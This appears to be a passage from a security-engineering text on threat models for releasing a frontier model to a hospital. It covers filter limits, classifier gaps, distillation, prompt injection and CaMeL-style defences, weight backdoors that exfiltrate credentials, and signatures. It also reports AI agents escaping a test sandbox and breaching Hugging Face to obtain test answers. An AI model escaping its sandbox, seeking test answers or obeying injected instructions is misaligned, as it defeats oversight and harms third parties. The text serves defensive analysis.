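Ball and colleagues prove that some model has this weakness by constructing one that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys them. They admit that this behaviour may be contrived. They don't show that Fable 5 or any other real model acts this way, or estimate how often ordinary jailbreaks succeed. The theorem concerns only filters that can't look inside the model while it runs, so it doesn't apply directly to Fable 5's probe, which looks inside.

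A provider can filter the model's answers instead of the prompts, which can work if harmful answers are easy to recognise. A complete recipe for a known toxin is easier to judge than a novel genetic sequence, whose effects even an expert may be unable to predict. Ball and colleagues also prove that in some cases no efficient filter can tell harmful outputs from safe ones, even if it runs for longer than the model. They construct both the model and the standard of harm, so this result too limits only what filters can guarantee in general.

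Two further theorems show that no practical filter can detect the attacker's prompts if the model shares a secret with the attacker or has a public key that the attacker can use. This holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. These theorems rest on more standard cryptographic assumptions than time-lock puzzles, and they apply to an adversary with write access, who could train the required behaviour into the weights.

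A provider could address this with a filter as powerful as the model, but Ball and colleagues object that the provider would then have to make sure the filter itself was trustworthy, and might as well use it in place of the model. This objection is weaker when the filter only has to judge text while the model does long, difficult work. Running a strong filter on every request would still take a lot of compute, so Anthropic checks most traffic only with a probe that needs little.

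### Traffic that never reached the classifiers

The largest known failure of Anthropic's biological classifiers came from a software setting rather than a clever prompt. The setting was meant only for internal use, but from May 2025 to April 2026 it switched off the classifiers for all traffic from the outside contractors who rate and test the company's models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which cites the company's August 2026 Risk Report. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. About 50,000 people had this access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

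Identity checks didn't make up for the gap. The contractors' employers had vetted them, but Anthropic wrote that even the less skilled kind of person it worries about could probably have passed the vetting at many of those firms and been hired.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the stored conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few were potentially dual-use. This is fairly reassuring, especially as most conversations were short, but it depends on one model's ability to spot dangerous biology. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, and said similar gaps now seemed more likely.

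The second failure involved the API key that contractors used to reach Mythos Preview. There, too, the model ran without biological classifiers that block responses, and Anthropic found out only from an outside tip. It acted quickly once it knew, so nearly all of the exposure occurred while it was unaware of the problem.

A classifier's test results apply only to the traffic it checks. If dangerous requests are spread evenly across all traffic, a classifier that checks a share $c$ of requests and stops a share $q$ of the dangerous ones it checks will stop $cq$ of all dangerous requests. With $c = 0.98$ and $q = 0.99$, that is about 97%. But an adversary who finds a route in the unchecked 2% can send every dangerous request through it, and the classifier will stop none of them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on that document, the blogger thezvi (2026) suspects that someone who claims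 to have got around the classifiers may well have avoided them altogether. The company should therefore regularly send harmless test requests that the classifiers ought to block through every route to the model, including those for contractors and staff. It should also keep the log separate from the classifiers, so that one setting can't disable both.

### Copying a model through its outputs

An adversary can also train another model on a hosted model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that the resulting models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but the provider can't revoke it.

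The company's Risk Report counts an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in coding, hacking or biology. Price is not a major obstacle, since 10,000 transcripts with 20,000 output tokens each would cost about $10,000 at Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, plus a charge for input.

Rate limits on individual accounts don't help much. One commercial network that resold access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, according to learn-anthropic.pages.dev's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, a summary of Anthropic's post. With that many accounts, an attacker could collect 10,000 transcripts without using any account twice. The provider has to recognise that the accounts belong together, from signs such as highly repetitive prompts and heavy traffic aimed at a few valuable skills. This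 is hard when the network mixes the attacker's requests with those of ordinary customers.

Anthropic also makes each transcript less useful for training. It gives users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. For Fable 5, it also uses a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to shorten and rewrite comments of 50 to 500 tokens that Fable 5 makes between tool calls. Both measures hide some of the steps that a student model could learn from, but they also make it harder for honest developers to see what their agent is doing.

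Anthropic measured the defences' effect by training base models on transcripts from its live service. The defences clearly reduced how much these models improved at coding and hacking, but results in biology were mixed. A bug weakened the rewriting on one service for a few days after Fable 5's launch, and the Risk Report describes the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. Only one of the misuse cases that Anthropic described in September involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and that case was distillation.

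The mixed result in biology matters most for accounts with special permissions. The biology classifiers send virology questions to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so an outsider who distils Fable 5 gets mostly Opus 4.8's answers on that subject. The gene-therapy group has an exemption, so its members can collect Fable 5's own answers. A dishonest member could save them over several months at the pace of normal research, which would look much like the work the company had approved.

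## Partial control of the software that uses the model

The company's filters check what the hospital sends to the model and what the model returns, but not what the hospital's software then does with an answer. An adversary who wrote the database plug-in can therefore do harm without sending a suspicious prompt or seeing any weights.

### Seven components an adversary might hold

The table lists seven parts of the consuming software that somebody could compromise separately.

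| Component | What control of it allows | Release controls it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| File loader, which reads the weights into memory | Running code on that machine, or loading different weights | Signature checks that the loader performs, safeguards in the weights, other controls on the same machine |
| Prompt template | Rewriting the standing instructions and the tool descriptions | Rules that exist only in the prompt |
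| Retrieval source | Putting chosen text in front of the model | The model's own judgement about which instructions to follow |
| Plug-in | Falsifying results, reading what passes through, using any password it holds | Checks in the same process, and limits that depend on that password |
| Output parser | Turning an approved answer into a different request | Filters that read the answer before the parser does |
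| Tool dispatcher | Calling any tool the application can call, with or without the model | Every check that runs before the dispatcher |
| Log | Deleting or inventing records | Review across many requests, and any revocation based on it |

The software that loads the model file is easy to overlook as a point of attack. Developers have often distributed models in Pickle, a format that can run arbitrary code when the file is opened. F5 Labs researchers quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* say attackers have used Pickle to hide programs in model files. A hospital that opens such a file could lose control of the machine before the model runs.

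An adversary who controls the parser can make the software do something the filter didn't approve. For example, the filter might approve a request for one trial's records, and the parser could then change it into a request for every record in the hospital. To catch this, a check has to examine the final request, after parsing.

Control of the log lets nothing through at first, but it can hide everything that happens later. Kadir links the records of the tutoring system in a chain, where each entry's hash covers the one before:

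$$c_i = H(c_{i-1}, \text{record}_i).$$

In a hash-chained log, editing an old record changes every later hash. Someone who controls the log writer can still add false new records, and can rebuild the whole chain undetected unless another party keeps a copy of a recent hash.

### Naming the parts the adversary does not hold

An adversary can control some but not all of these seven components in $2^7 - 2 = 126$ ways. An outsider who edits one retrieved web page has "partial control" of the software, and so does an intruder who runs the tool dispatcher. The intruder can place orders directly, while the outsider can only try to get the model to request one. The phrase is useful to a designer only if the threat model also names the components that the adversary does not control.

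Let $T$ be a control's trusted computing base, the set of components that must behave correctly for it to hold, and let $H$ be the components the adversary holds. The control needs

$$H \cap T = \varnothing .$$

This is necessary but not sufficient, because a component that no adversary has touched may still have a bug. A small $T$ leaves fewer parts to defend and less code to get right.

The control also needs complete mediation, which means that every action it governs must pass through its check. A designer can test for this by drawing every route from the model's output to an effect in the world, then crossing out the release function. If any route remains, mediation is incomplete, and an adversary who finds that route can bypass the control, however good the check is on the other routes.

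### A release function for an untrusted generator

Kadir's tutoring system applies both ideas and leaves the model that drafts replies outside the trusted computing base. In the stricter mode, the student receives

$$\tilde{y} = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } C_a(y,z) \text{ and } V_a(y,\mathcal{H},z) \text{ both pass},\\ F_a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $y$ is the draft, $a$ is the kind of help the platform has decided to give, and $z$ is the authorisation record. $C_a$ is a fast checker with fixed rules, $V_a$ is a second model that reads the whole conversation $\mathcal{H}$, and $F_a$ is a stock reply.

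The authorisation record comes from a teacher, an accessibility plan or the platform's policy, and it applies only to the current problem. It doesn't change when a student types "my teacher says I can see the answer". In Kadir's tests, the system rejected all 20 such claims and all 20 records for a different problem, and it accepted all 60 legitimate requests.

An error from the checker counts as a refusal. This rule matters because checkers do fail. In one trial run that Kadir abandoned, all 38 calls to the second model failed, so a system that let drafts through on error would have had no second check. However, the rule also lets anyone who can crash the checker stop the tutor from giving useful answers.

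In the main experiment, a panel of three models found no leaks under the strictest setting, but that setting replaced nearly every reply. In Kadir's further tests, the fast checker and its stock replies alone cut the leaks from 181 to 11. With the second model added, there were 14 leaks, so that model brought no measurable benefit.

Kadir then finalized the method before trying 480 attacks on 40 new problems. Leaks fell from 42 to 8. The checks missed seven of the eight, and the other occurred when a stock reply turned a safe conversation into a leak. Six of the eight concerned the same problem.

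Even these figures may overstate the release function's effect. In a sample of replies rated by three people, at least two raters found leaks in 32 of 117 unprotected replies and 16 of 119 released ones. The panel of models had flagged only about a tenth of the replies in which they found leaks. Kadir treats the human ratings as exploratory because they were added to the planned tests later, and the raters often disagreed. Still, the ratings suggest that the release function halved the leaks instead of nearly eliminating them.

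Kadir also acknowledges that a wrong reference answer can cause a bad decision, and that the guarantee no longer holds if someone compromises the trusted code or finds an output channel that bypasses the release function.

The structure is easier to reuse in other software than the checker is. At the hospital, a release function can compare the table, columns and patients in a database query with the researcher's permissions, which is easier than judging prose because both are structured data. Help with a virus is harder to check than help with a school exercise, because the tutor's checker can look for the correct answer, but nobody can list every dangerous answer about viruses in advance. The stock reply isn't always suitable either. A student can wait for help, but refusing an urgent order for blood-test reagent might harm a patient.

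### Instructions hidden in retrieved text

An indirect prompt injection is a malicious instruction that an adversary puts in content the model will read during a task, such as an email, a web page or a database entry. The user never sees the instruction, whereas in a direct injection the user types it. The adversary needs to control only one source the model retrieves from, such as a published preprint.

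Developers can train models to ignore instructions in retrieved text, mark that text as untrusted, or filter it. These defences all depend on a model recognising the attack, and adaptive attackers have beaten most of the published ones. Developers can instead accept that the model may be fooled and prevent retrieved text from determining which actions the system takes.

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), does this by splitting the work between two models. At the hospital it would go roughly like this:

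1. A privileged model sees the researcher's question and the list of tools, but no retrieved text. It writes a short program: query the trial's records, pick out the bad reactions, look up the stock of reagent, and report both.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs someone to read untrusted text, it passes the text to a quarantined model that has no tools. That model returns a value, such as a list of names, and the privileged model never sees the text.
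4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a policy.

A hidden instruction to order materials can't add an order, because the program has no line that places one, but it can still corrupt a value. If the program emails a summary to an address it found in a document, an adversary can change the address. The labels and policies are meant to stop that email. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) lists what the design trusts: the user's request, the system's instructions and the output of some tools. The interpreter belongs on that list too, because it enforces the rest of the design.

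### What CaMeL costs

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL originally stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, with comparable performance on ordinary tasks. Researchers who later reran CaMeL confirm its security but report a larger loss of usefulness than the original result showed.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the models' success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. One reason is that the privileged model must write code to parse each tool's output before seeing any of it. The researchers had to add a description of the output's format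 to every tool to get reasonable results.

They also ran CaMeL without any security policies, which makes it more useful but less safe. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) turned the policies on for a set of banking tasks. CaMeL then blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 tasks, about half as many as with the policies off. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks of one type succeeded against one model. Separating the two models is therefore not enough to stop these attacks, and the policies that do stop them account for much of the loss in usefulness.

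Garby and colleagues also found gaps in how CaMeL tracks information. For example, a program might set a variable `rich` to true, then change it to false if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never labels `rich` as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high.

There are attacks that no design of this type can prevent. If a user tells an agent to pay whatever bill is in a file, and an adversary has edited the bill, the agent follows its instructions correctly when it pays the edited bill. A researcher who asks the hospital's software to "follow the protocol in this document" takes the same risk.

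### Attacks that cross between agents

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The agent that read the database safely handled the text as data. But the coordinating agent pasted the text into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

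Their remedy gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter blocks any tool's output from entering the instruction channel. With this defence, none of the 949 attempted attacks on each of the five models succeeded, but usefulness fell by another 3.2 points on average. For some models, the result is weak evidence that the defence works, because they already resisted attacks without it. GPT-5.5, for example, resisted every attack in the test with no defence. Attackers who adapt their methods might also do better.

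Other follow-ups try to catch problems earlier or prove more. Nikolaou and colleagues check the whole program before any tool runs. A hospital could require, for example,

$$\mathbf{AG}(\text{order} \Rightarrow \text{approved}),$$

which means that at every step on every possible path, an order needs approval. If a program breaks the rule, the checker shows the model a path on which it fails, and the model can try again.

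Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language in which every value carries a label, and proved its main security properties with a proof checker. Their agent matched the usefulness of CaMeL without policies, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. In both, the agent's own program had explicitly marked untrusted data as trusted. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The defended agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended one, and one attack using altered pixels got past its strongest check.

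### Putting the check where the action happens

CaMeL trusts the program that runs the agent. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) instead assumes that the adversary may control the model and all the agent software around it. It trusts four components outside that software: a gateway that handles sensitive reads, a store for protected data, a policy engine and an executor. Only the executor can call the services that act on the outside world.

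When the agent proposes an action, the gateway adds the authenticated identity of the user and writes the full request $\rho$ in a fixed format. It then computes a code,

$$h = \text{HMAC}_k(\rho),$$

using a key $k$ that the agent doesn't have. The policy engine approves that exact $h$. Before acting, the executor recomputes the code from the request it has received. If the agent has changed the recipient since the approval, the codes differ and the executor rejects the request. Each approval also expires and works only once.

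The gateway keeps sensitive data in the store and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary. The agent can pass the number along but can't exchange it for the data. The gateway must withhold the data because blocking an action at the end doesn't help if the agent has already read a secret and can slip it into another message.

Ma and Schmid tried 25 ways to misuse or forge approvals, and the executor rejected all of them and accepted four legitimate requests. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 4 of 629 cases (0.64%), compared with 31.48% without a defence. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 70.1% to 60.8%. When they ran CaMeL on the same benchmark, it stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

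In all four successful attacks, the policy permitted the action but the agent applied it to the wrong person or object. The executor can enforce a policy exactly and still do something harmful if the policy is too loose.

### Replaced weights

Reading a model's weights and replacing them cause different problems. A state that copies the weights of the hospital's model does not change the answers the hospital receives, whereas someone who replaces the weights can change every answer without knowing what the original file contained. Secrecy protects against copying, and integrity checks on the file protect against replacement. Users of a publicly available model still need those checks to know that they have the right file, even though its weights are not secret.

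Replaced weights may contain a backdoor that a chosen trigger activates. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to work normally until the system date reached a certain year. The models then added a second, hidden tool call that sent the user's credentials to an outside address. This happened on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and no reply mentioned it. Scores on 18 benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor.

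In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) made one model produce a marker phrase on cue by changing about 0.0002% of its weights. The change didn't alter the model's most likely next word on any of eight ordinary test prompts. Tanveer's scanner identified four of five models with backdoors, but it labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious", so it can help an investigator but can't confirm that a model is safe to use.

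A release function helps here because it already treats the model as untrusted and can reject a hidden tool call. Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor, which examines each tool call before it runs, caught every malicious call in their test, but these were all copies of the same call, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would catch others. It also wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls, which is about 35 false alarms a day if the hospital's software makes 2,000 calls a day. The monitor uses its own models, which belong to the trusted computing base, so the hospital has to protect their weights from replacement too.

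Checking actions doesn't help when the text itself does the damage, such as false advice about a patient's treatment.

In *ServeGuard*, Dahlem and Vieira (2026) try to prove that adapters, small files of extra weights that modify a public model, don't contain one kind of backdoor. The publisher builds the adapter to respond only to parts of the model's internal state that a declared monitor can observe, then proves this without revealing the part of the adapter that the proof covers. A recipient can check the proof in under half a second. The proof doesn't cover backdoors that the monitor could observe but fails to recognise, and nobody has proved that the monitor observes the right parts of the internal state.

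### What a signature proves

In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance on open-weight models. They advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior", meaning to find out where a file came from before testing what it does. Testing can't show whether a file is the one its developer published, and a backdoor may not activate during the tests. They recommend using a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file is the developer's. If a model has no signature, they say the company should record its integrity as an open risk.

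The developer computes a hash of the file and signs it with a private key. Anyone who has the matching public key $pk$ can then check the signature $\sigma$:

$$\text{Verify}(pk,\ H(\text{file}),\ \sigma) = \text{true}.$$

CoSAI (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI, presents such signatures as a way to establish trust between those who produce models and those who use them. What a signature proves is rather narrow: somebody with the private key signed exactly this file. It leaves several possibilities open:

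- The developer, or an insider, may have put a backdoor in the model before signing it.
- A thief may have used the key. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) makes the same point about the keys in attestation.
- The server may have loaded a different file from the one that somebody checked.
- The file may be an old version with a known flaw.

A signature also stops matching once anyone compresses or fine-tunes the model. If the hospital does either, it should verify the original file first and then sign the modified version.

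Many open models have an unclear history. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and their documentation can be false. Cisco's tool compares the weights of two models to assess whether they share an origin. This comparison could expose a modified copy presented as new work, but it doesn't show whether the modification was harmful.

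### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* summarises a review by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a second model, with their safeguards switched off. The models ran in a sandbox whose only link to the internet was a proxy for downloading software packages.

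The models found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy and used it to get out. They then attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that it might have the answers to their test. They combined flaws in the system that processes datasets to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers. From there they collected credentials, moved through internal systems and copied parts of three sets of solutions, which turned out to belong to a different test. The intrusion lasted about four days, and no human told the models how to do it.

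Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own models several days later, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*.

The sandbox's only exit was a proxy, so OpenAI had come close to complete mediation. That didn't help, because the proxy was part of the trusted computing base and had a flaw.

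Help Net Security reports that the models took test solutions and does not mention altered model files. But an intruder with enough access to a distribution platform could replace both a model and the hash displayed beside it, and a user who checked one against the other would find a match. A signature would still expose the swap if the developer kept the private key off the platform and the user had obtained the public key independently of the platform, but not if the platform stored the developers' keys.

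The attack also makes the adversary harder to classify, because a threat model that grades people by money, training and motive might have no category for a software agent trying to get the answers to a test. The agents tried many things at once and made strange mistakes, such as repeating steps that had already worked and leaving encryption keys behind. Defenders can't count on future adversaries making such mistakes or needing sleep. The logs were essential to the response. Hugging Face used more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the attack.

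### A compromised plug-in at the hospital

Suppose the hospital has records on 60,000 patients, 40 of whom are in the gene-therapy trial. A researcher asks which of the 40 reacted badly to the viral vector and whether there is enough reagent to repeat their tests. The correct answer names three patients, but the author of the database plug-in wants all 60,000 records.

With the check inside the application, the request goes like this:

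1. The model asks for the trial's bad reactions. The application compares the query with the researcher's permissions and approves it.
2. The application gives the plug-in the approved query and the database password. The plug-in runs the query, then runs another that copies all 60,000 records.
3. The plug-in returns the three correct names, along with a hidden instruction to order a large quantity of some material. The model requests the order.
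4. The application's check might block the order. But the plug-in runs in the same process, so it can switch the check off in memory, or find the password for the ordering service and place the order itself.
5. The log shows one approved query.

The application's check worked correctly, but it had no control over what the plug-in did next.

Now suppose that the hospital moves the check to the services that act:

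1. The model asks for the same records. A release function on a separate server identifies the researcher, checks the query and issues an approval code for that exact query. Only the release function and the database service have the key that produces valid codes.
2. The plug-in receives the query and the code, but no password. If it asks the database service for all 60,000 records instead, the code doesn't match and the service refuses. If it sends the approved query again, the service sees that someone has already used the code.
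3. The database service encrypts the results for the release function and signs them. The release function passes them to the screen the researcher is using, and the plug-in can't read or alter them on the way.
4. If the model requests an order, the ordering service asks for a separate approval. The release function requires a member of staff to confirm every order on a screen that the application doesn't control, and nobody does.

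If the plug-in runs inside the application, it can still request approvals in the researcher's name and try to collect anything the researcher is allowed to see. It can't read encrypted results, but the model needs some of the data in readable form to answer questions, and the plug-in can reach whatever enters the application. The hospital should therefore assume that the plug-in could obtain the records of all 40 trial patients. That is serious, but far fewer than 60,000, and the database service keeps its own log of every query.

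### Three assumptions behind the better design

The arrangement works only if nothing can bypass the release function. An old reporting account that can read the database directly would defeat it, as would a backup on a shared drive or an image link with patient data in its address. Ma and Schmid recommend keeping a list of every service that can act on the outside world. The hospital needs to update the list whenever it adds a tool, because a new route is unchecked until somebody connects it to the release function.

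The plug-in must not have the database password, and the application must not have the key that produces approval codes. If both are in one configuration file, an adversary who reads that file can approve their own requests. The ordering service also needs a different password from the database, so that a leak of one doesn't expose the other.

**No shared administrator.** Suppose that an adversary has to compromise both the application and the release function to reach the records, and that each has an independent 5% chance of compromise in a year. The chance of losing both is $0.05^2$, or 0.25%. If one administrator account controls both and has a 2% chance of compromise, the total becomes

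$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.0025 \approx 0.022,$$

or about 2.2%, roughly nine times as high. The intruders at Hugging Face collected credentials and used them to move between systems, which is how one stolen account can defeat two separate controls.

At the hospital, a member of the research group administers the group's application, so that person must not also administer the database service or the release function. A large hospital can give those jobs to different teams, but in a small one the same two or three people may run everything. The small hospital's threat model should then assume that anyone using one of their accounts can bypass all of the hospital's checks.

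## Choosing a release and testing the assumptions it rests on

The company still has to decide how the hospital will get the model. It can host the full model, install it at the hospital with encrypted weights, or publish the weights. A published version would have to lack virology knowledge.

### Three releases against four adversaries

The table compares these releases against the four adversaries described earlier. It assumes that the company has lifted its biology filters for the gene-therapy group and that the hospital has a release function on a separate server.

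| Release | Adversary | Control that still works | Assumption behind it | Loss if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | Outside user | Classifiers and account checks | All traffic passes through them, and the user can't afford enough attempts | Dangerous answers, until the company closes the account |
| Hosted | Authorised customer | Vetting, review of stored traffic, revocation | Misuse looks different from the group's normal work | Full virology answers, perhaps enough to train another model |
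| Hosted | State with stolen weights | None on its own copy; the release function for the records | Nothing bypasses the release function | The patient records |
| Hosted | Plug-in author | The release function | The plug-in holds no database password, and no shared administrator account exists | All 60,000 records instead of 40 |
| Encrypted | Outside user | The hospital's login | Nobody steals or lends a login | Answers from a model whose traffic the company can't see |
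| Encrypted | Authorised customer | The enclave and the key service | Nobody attaches equipment to the server's memory | The whole model, permanently |
| Encrypted | State with stolen weights | None on its own copy; the release function for the records | Nothing bypasses the release function | The patient records |
| Encrypted | Plug-in author | The release function; the enclave for the weights | As for the hosted model, and the plug-in runs outside the enclave | All 60,000 records, and perhaps the weights |
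| Open, without virology | Outside user | Filtered training data | Restoring the virology costs more than the user has | Help with virus design, permanently |
| Open, without virology | Authorised customer | Filtered training data | The customer can't supply the missing knowledge | The same |
| Open, without virology | State with stolen weights | None on its copy of the full model; the release function for the records | Nothing bypasses the release function | The patient records |
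| Open, without virology | Plug-in author | The release function; a signature check on the weights | As for the hosted model, and the developer's signing key is safe | All 60,000 records, or answers from a model that somebody has altered |

The release function protects the patient records under every release option, so protecting them gives the company little reason to prefer one option. Privacy law might give it a reason, since hosting puts any patient details in the prompts on the company's servers.

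The state's rows barely change either, because the state already has its own copy. The company might reason that this copy adds little, since a state with more than $10 million can already hire virologists, but it would still have to worry about who gets the file next. An encrypted release would matter more with a state that hasn't stolen the weights yet, because it would give that state another place to look for them.

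The releases differ most in how bad a failure would be. The company can recover from a jailbreak of the hosted model, but not from someone extracting the weights from an enclave or restoring virology knowledge to a published model. Most companies in this position should therefore host the full model.

If a hospital can't let patient data leave the building, the company can fall back on an encrypted release, but it should then insist on registered chips and a locked cage. Publishing the version without virology would do little for the gene-therapy group, and the authorised customer, an expert with a laboratory, could probably supply much of the missing knowledge.

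### Releasing in stages

A developer that hosts its model first can still choose either of the other two releases later. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can't take them back. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

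Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested it in controlled settings, then more people got access, including through an API. Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The stages gave the partners time to find problems, but couldn't stop a start-up from offering a version without refusals soon afterwards.

A stage is most useful if its results can stop the next one; otherwise it is mainly a delay. For example, the company could give ten vetted laboratories access for three months and decide beforehand not to add more if reviewers miss a planted case of misuse.

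*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) suggests two steps between hosting and full publication. One is a download for verified researchers only, similar to the way UK Biobank shares medical data. The other is a sandbox, where researchers experiment with a model without getting its weights. A sandbox is a form of hosting, so the company can still end access. A verified download puts a copy of the weights on each researcher's machine, so every new researcher adds another place they can leak from.

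### The register of assumptions

The decision to host depends on facts that may change after launch, so the designer should keep a register of them. The register below is for a company that hosts the full model and also publishes a version without virology. The company would maintain the first and last rows, and the hospital would maintain the other two.

| Assumption | Evidence | Test | Owner | Observation that would show it false | Fallback |
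|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights secret** from anyone with up to $50,000 and six months | An outside assessment close to RAND's level 3 | A hired team with that budget tries to remove a decoy file from the least secure place that holds a copy | Company's head of security | The decoy turns up outside, or a copy is missing from the inventory | Treat the weights as readable by everyone; replace any classifiers stolen with them; warn the authorities |
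| **Key secret**: only the release function and the database service have the key for approval codes | A review of every place that stores the key | Testers get the application's files and memory and look for the key | Hospital's database team | A valid code appears that the release function never issued | Stop all queries, change the key, check the log |
| **Release function untouched**, with no way around it | A map of every route to the records and the ordering service | Testers control the plug-in and the rest of the application | Hospital's security team | The database log shows a query with no matching approval | Disconnect the application; staff run urgent queries by hand |
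| **Budget bounded**: restoring virology in the published version costs more than $50,000 | Experiments with filtered training data on smaller models | A skilled team gets the weights, $50,000 and six months | Company's head of dangerous-capability testing | Somebody publishes a suitable dataset, a cheaper method or a restored model | Stop the downloads, warn others, and publish no stronger version |

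The fallbacks in the first and last rows are weak, although the UK AI Security Institute notes that halting downloads can still slow a model's spread. The assumptions in those rows therefore need the strongest evidence before launch. The hospital can recover more easily from a leaked key, but it can't take back records that an adversary has already copied.

An encrypted release would need another row for the master key, whose replacement would protect only future deliveries.

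Tse and colleagues divide people who might misuse open weights into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to the model developer's. Any of them could publish a restored model for the others, so the budget row in the register should use the budget of the richest person or group that might do so. That could be far more than $50,000. If the company can't rule out a group with that much money, it shouldn't rely on this row.

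The EU's voluntary code of practice for advanced AI models covers much of what goes into such a register. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires companies that sign it to explain in a report why a model's risks are acceptable, and to describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. They must update the report if one of those conditions occurs, after a serious incident, or when a model gets new tools or substantially more computing power to answer with. Even if none of these happens, they generally have to provide an update every six months for their most capable models.

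Under the code, executives who run research or products own the risks their work creates, and a different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how they manage those risks. For the register, this means the owner acts when an assumption fails, but somebody else should commission the test. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist for dividing these responsibilities.

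### Testing at the stated level of access

Nasr and colleagues found that published defences that had passed fixed tests mostly failed once attackers adapted to them. Testers therefore need to know how the defence works. The company should give them the design documents, the source code and its classifiers' training examples, and withhold only the secrets listed in the register. If an attack becomes easy once the testers have read the code, the defence also depended on the code staying secret, and that assumption needs its own row in the register.

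The designer should fix the money, time and number of attempts before the test starts, and ask the testers to report how much of each their first success used. The owner learns much more from "broken for $8,000 in three weeks" than from "failed". Under the EU code, testers must match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, according to the code's appendices, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. In 20 days, five testers would put in 100 working days, compared with about 130 for one adversary over six months. Those totals are reasonably close, but some attacks involve long training runs that extra people can't speed up.

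**Full access to the weights.** For the budget row, the testers should start with the weights file and try everything its future owners could try. Tse and colleagues list fine-tuning, direct edits, pruning (deleting some of the weights), compression, merging with other models and several other methods. The testers should also be able to put published papers in the prompt, since models trained on filtered data can use knowledge supplied there.

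Such tests can prove that a capability is within an adversary's reach, but they can't show that it is out of reach, because another attacker might succeed where the testers failed. Tse and colleagues' claim that the tests give a tighter upper bound on what an adversary could extract therefore seems too strong.

Testing the original file isn't enough, because people will fine-tune it, merge it with other models and connect it to tools, and the original evaluation doesn't carry over to these derivatives (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). The hosted model raises a similar problem. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, evaluations of biological risk have largely focused on standard deployment and covered trusted-access programmes less consistently. The gene-therapy group would be in such a programme,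 so the company has to test the version with the biology filters lifted as well as the public one.

To simulate a compromise, the hospital's testers need control of real components, starting with the plug-in. Extra access never makes an unchanged control safer, so the hospital can give the testers control of every component outside the trusted computing base at once, instead of having them try all 126 combinations of compromised parts. If the release function truly holds in that test, it also holds against an adversary who controls only some of those components.

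In a separate exercise, testers should compromise the trusted parts one at a time. A compromised release function fails by definition, but the hospital learns how much it loses and whether anyone notices. If the testers take over the release function on Monday and the database team doesn't see the false approvals until Thursday, the fallback starts three days late.

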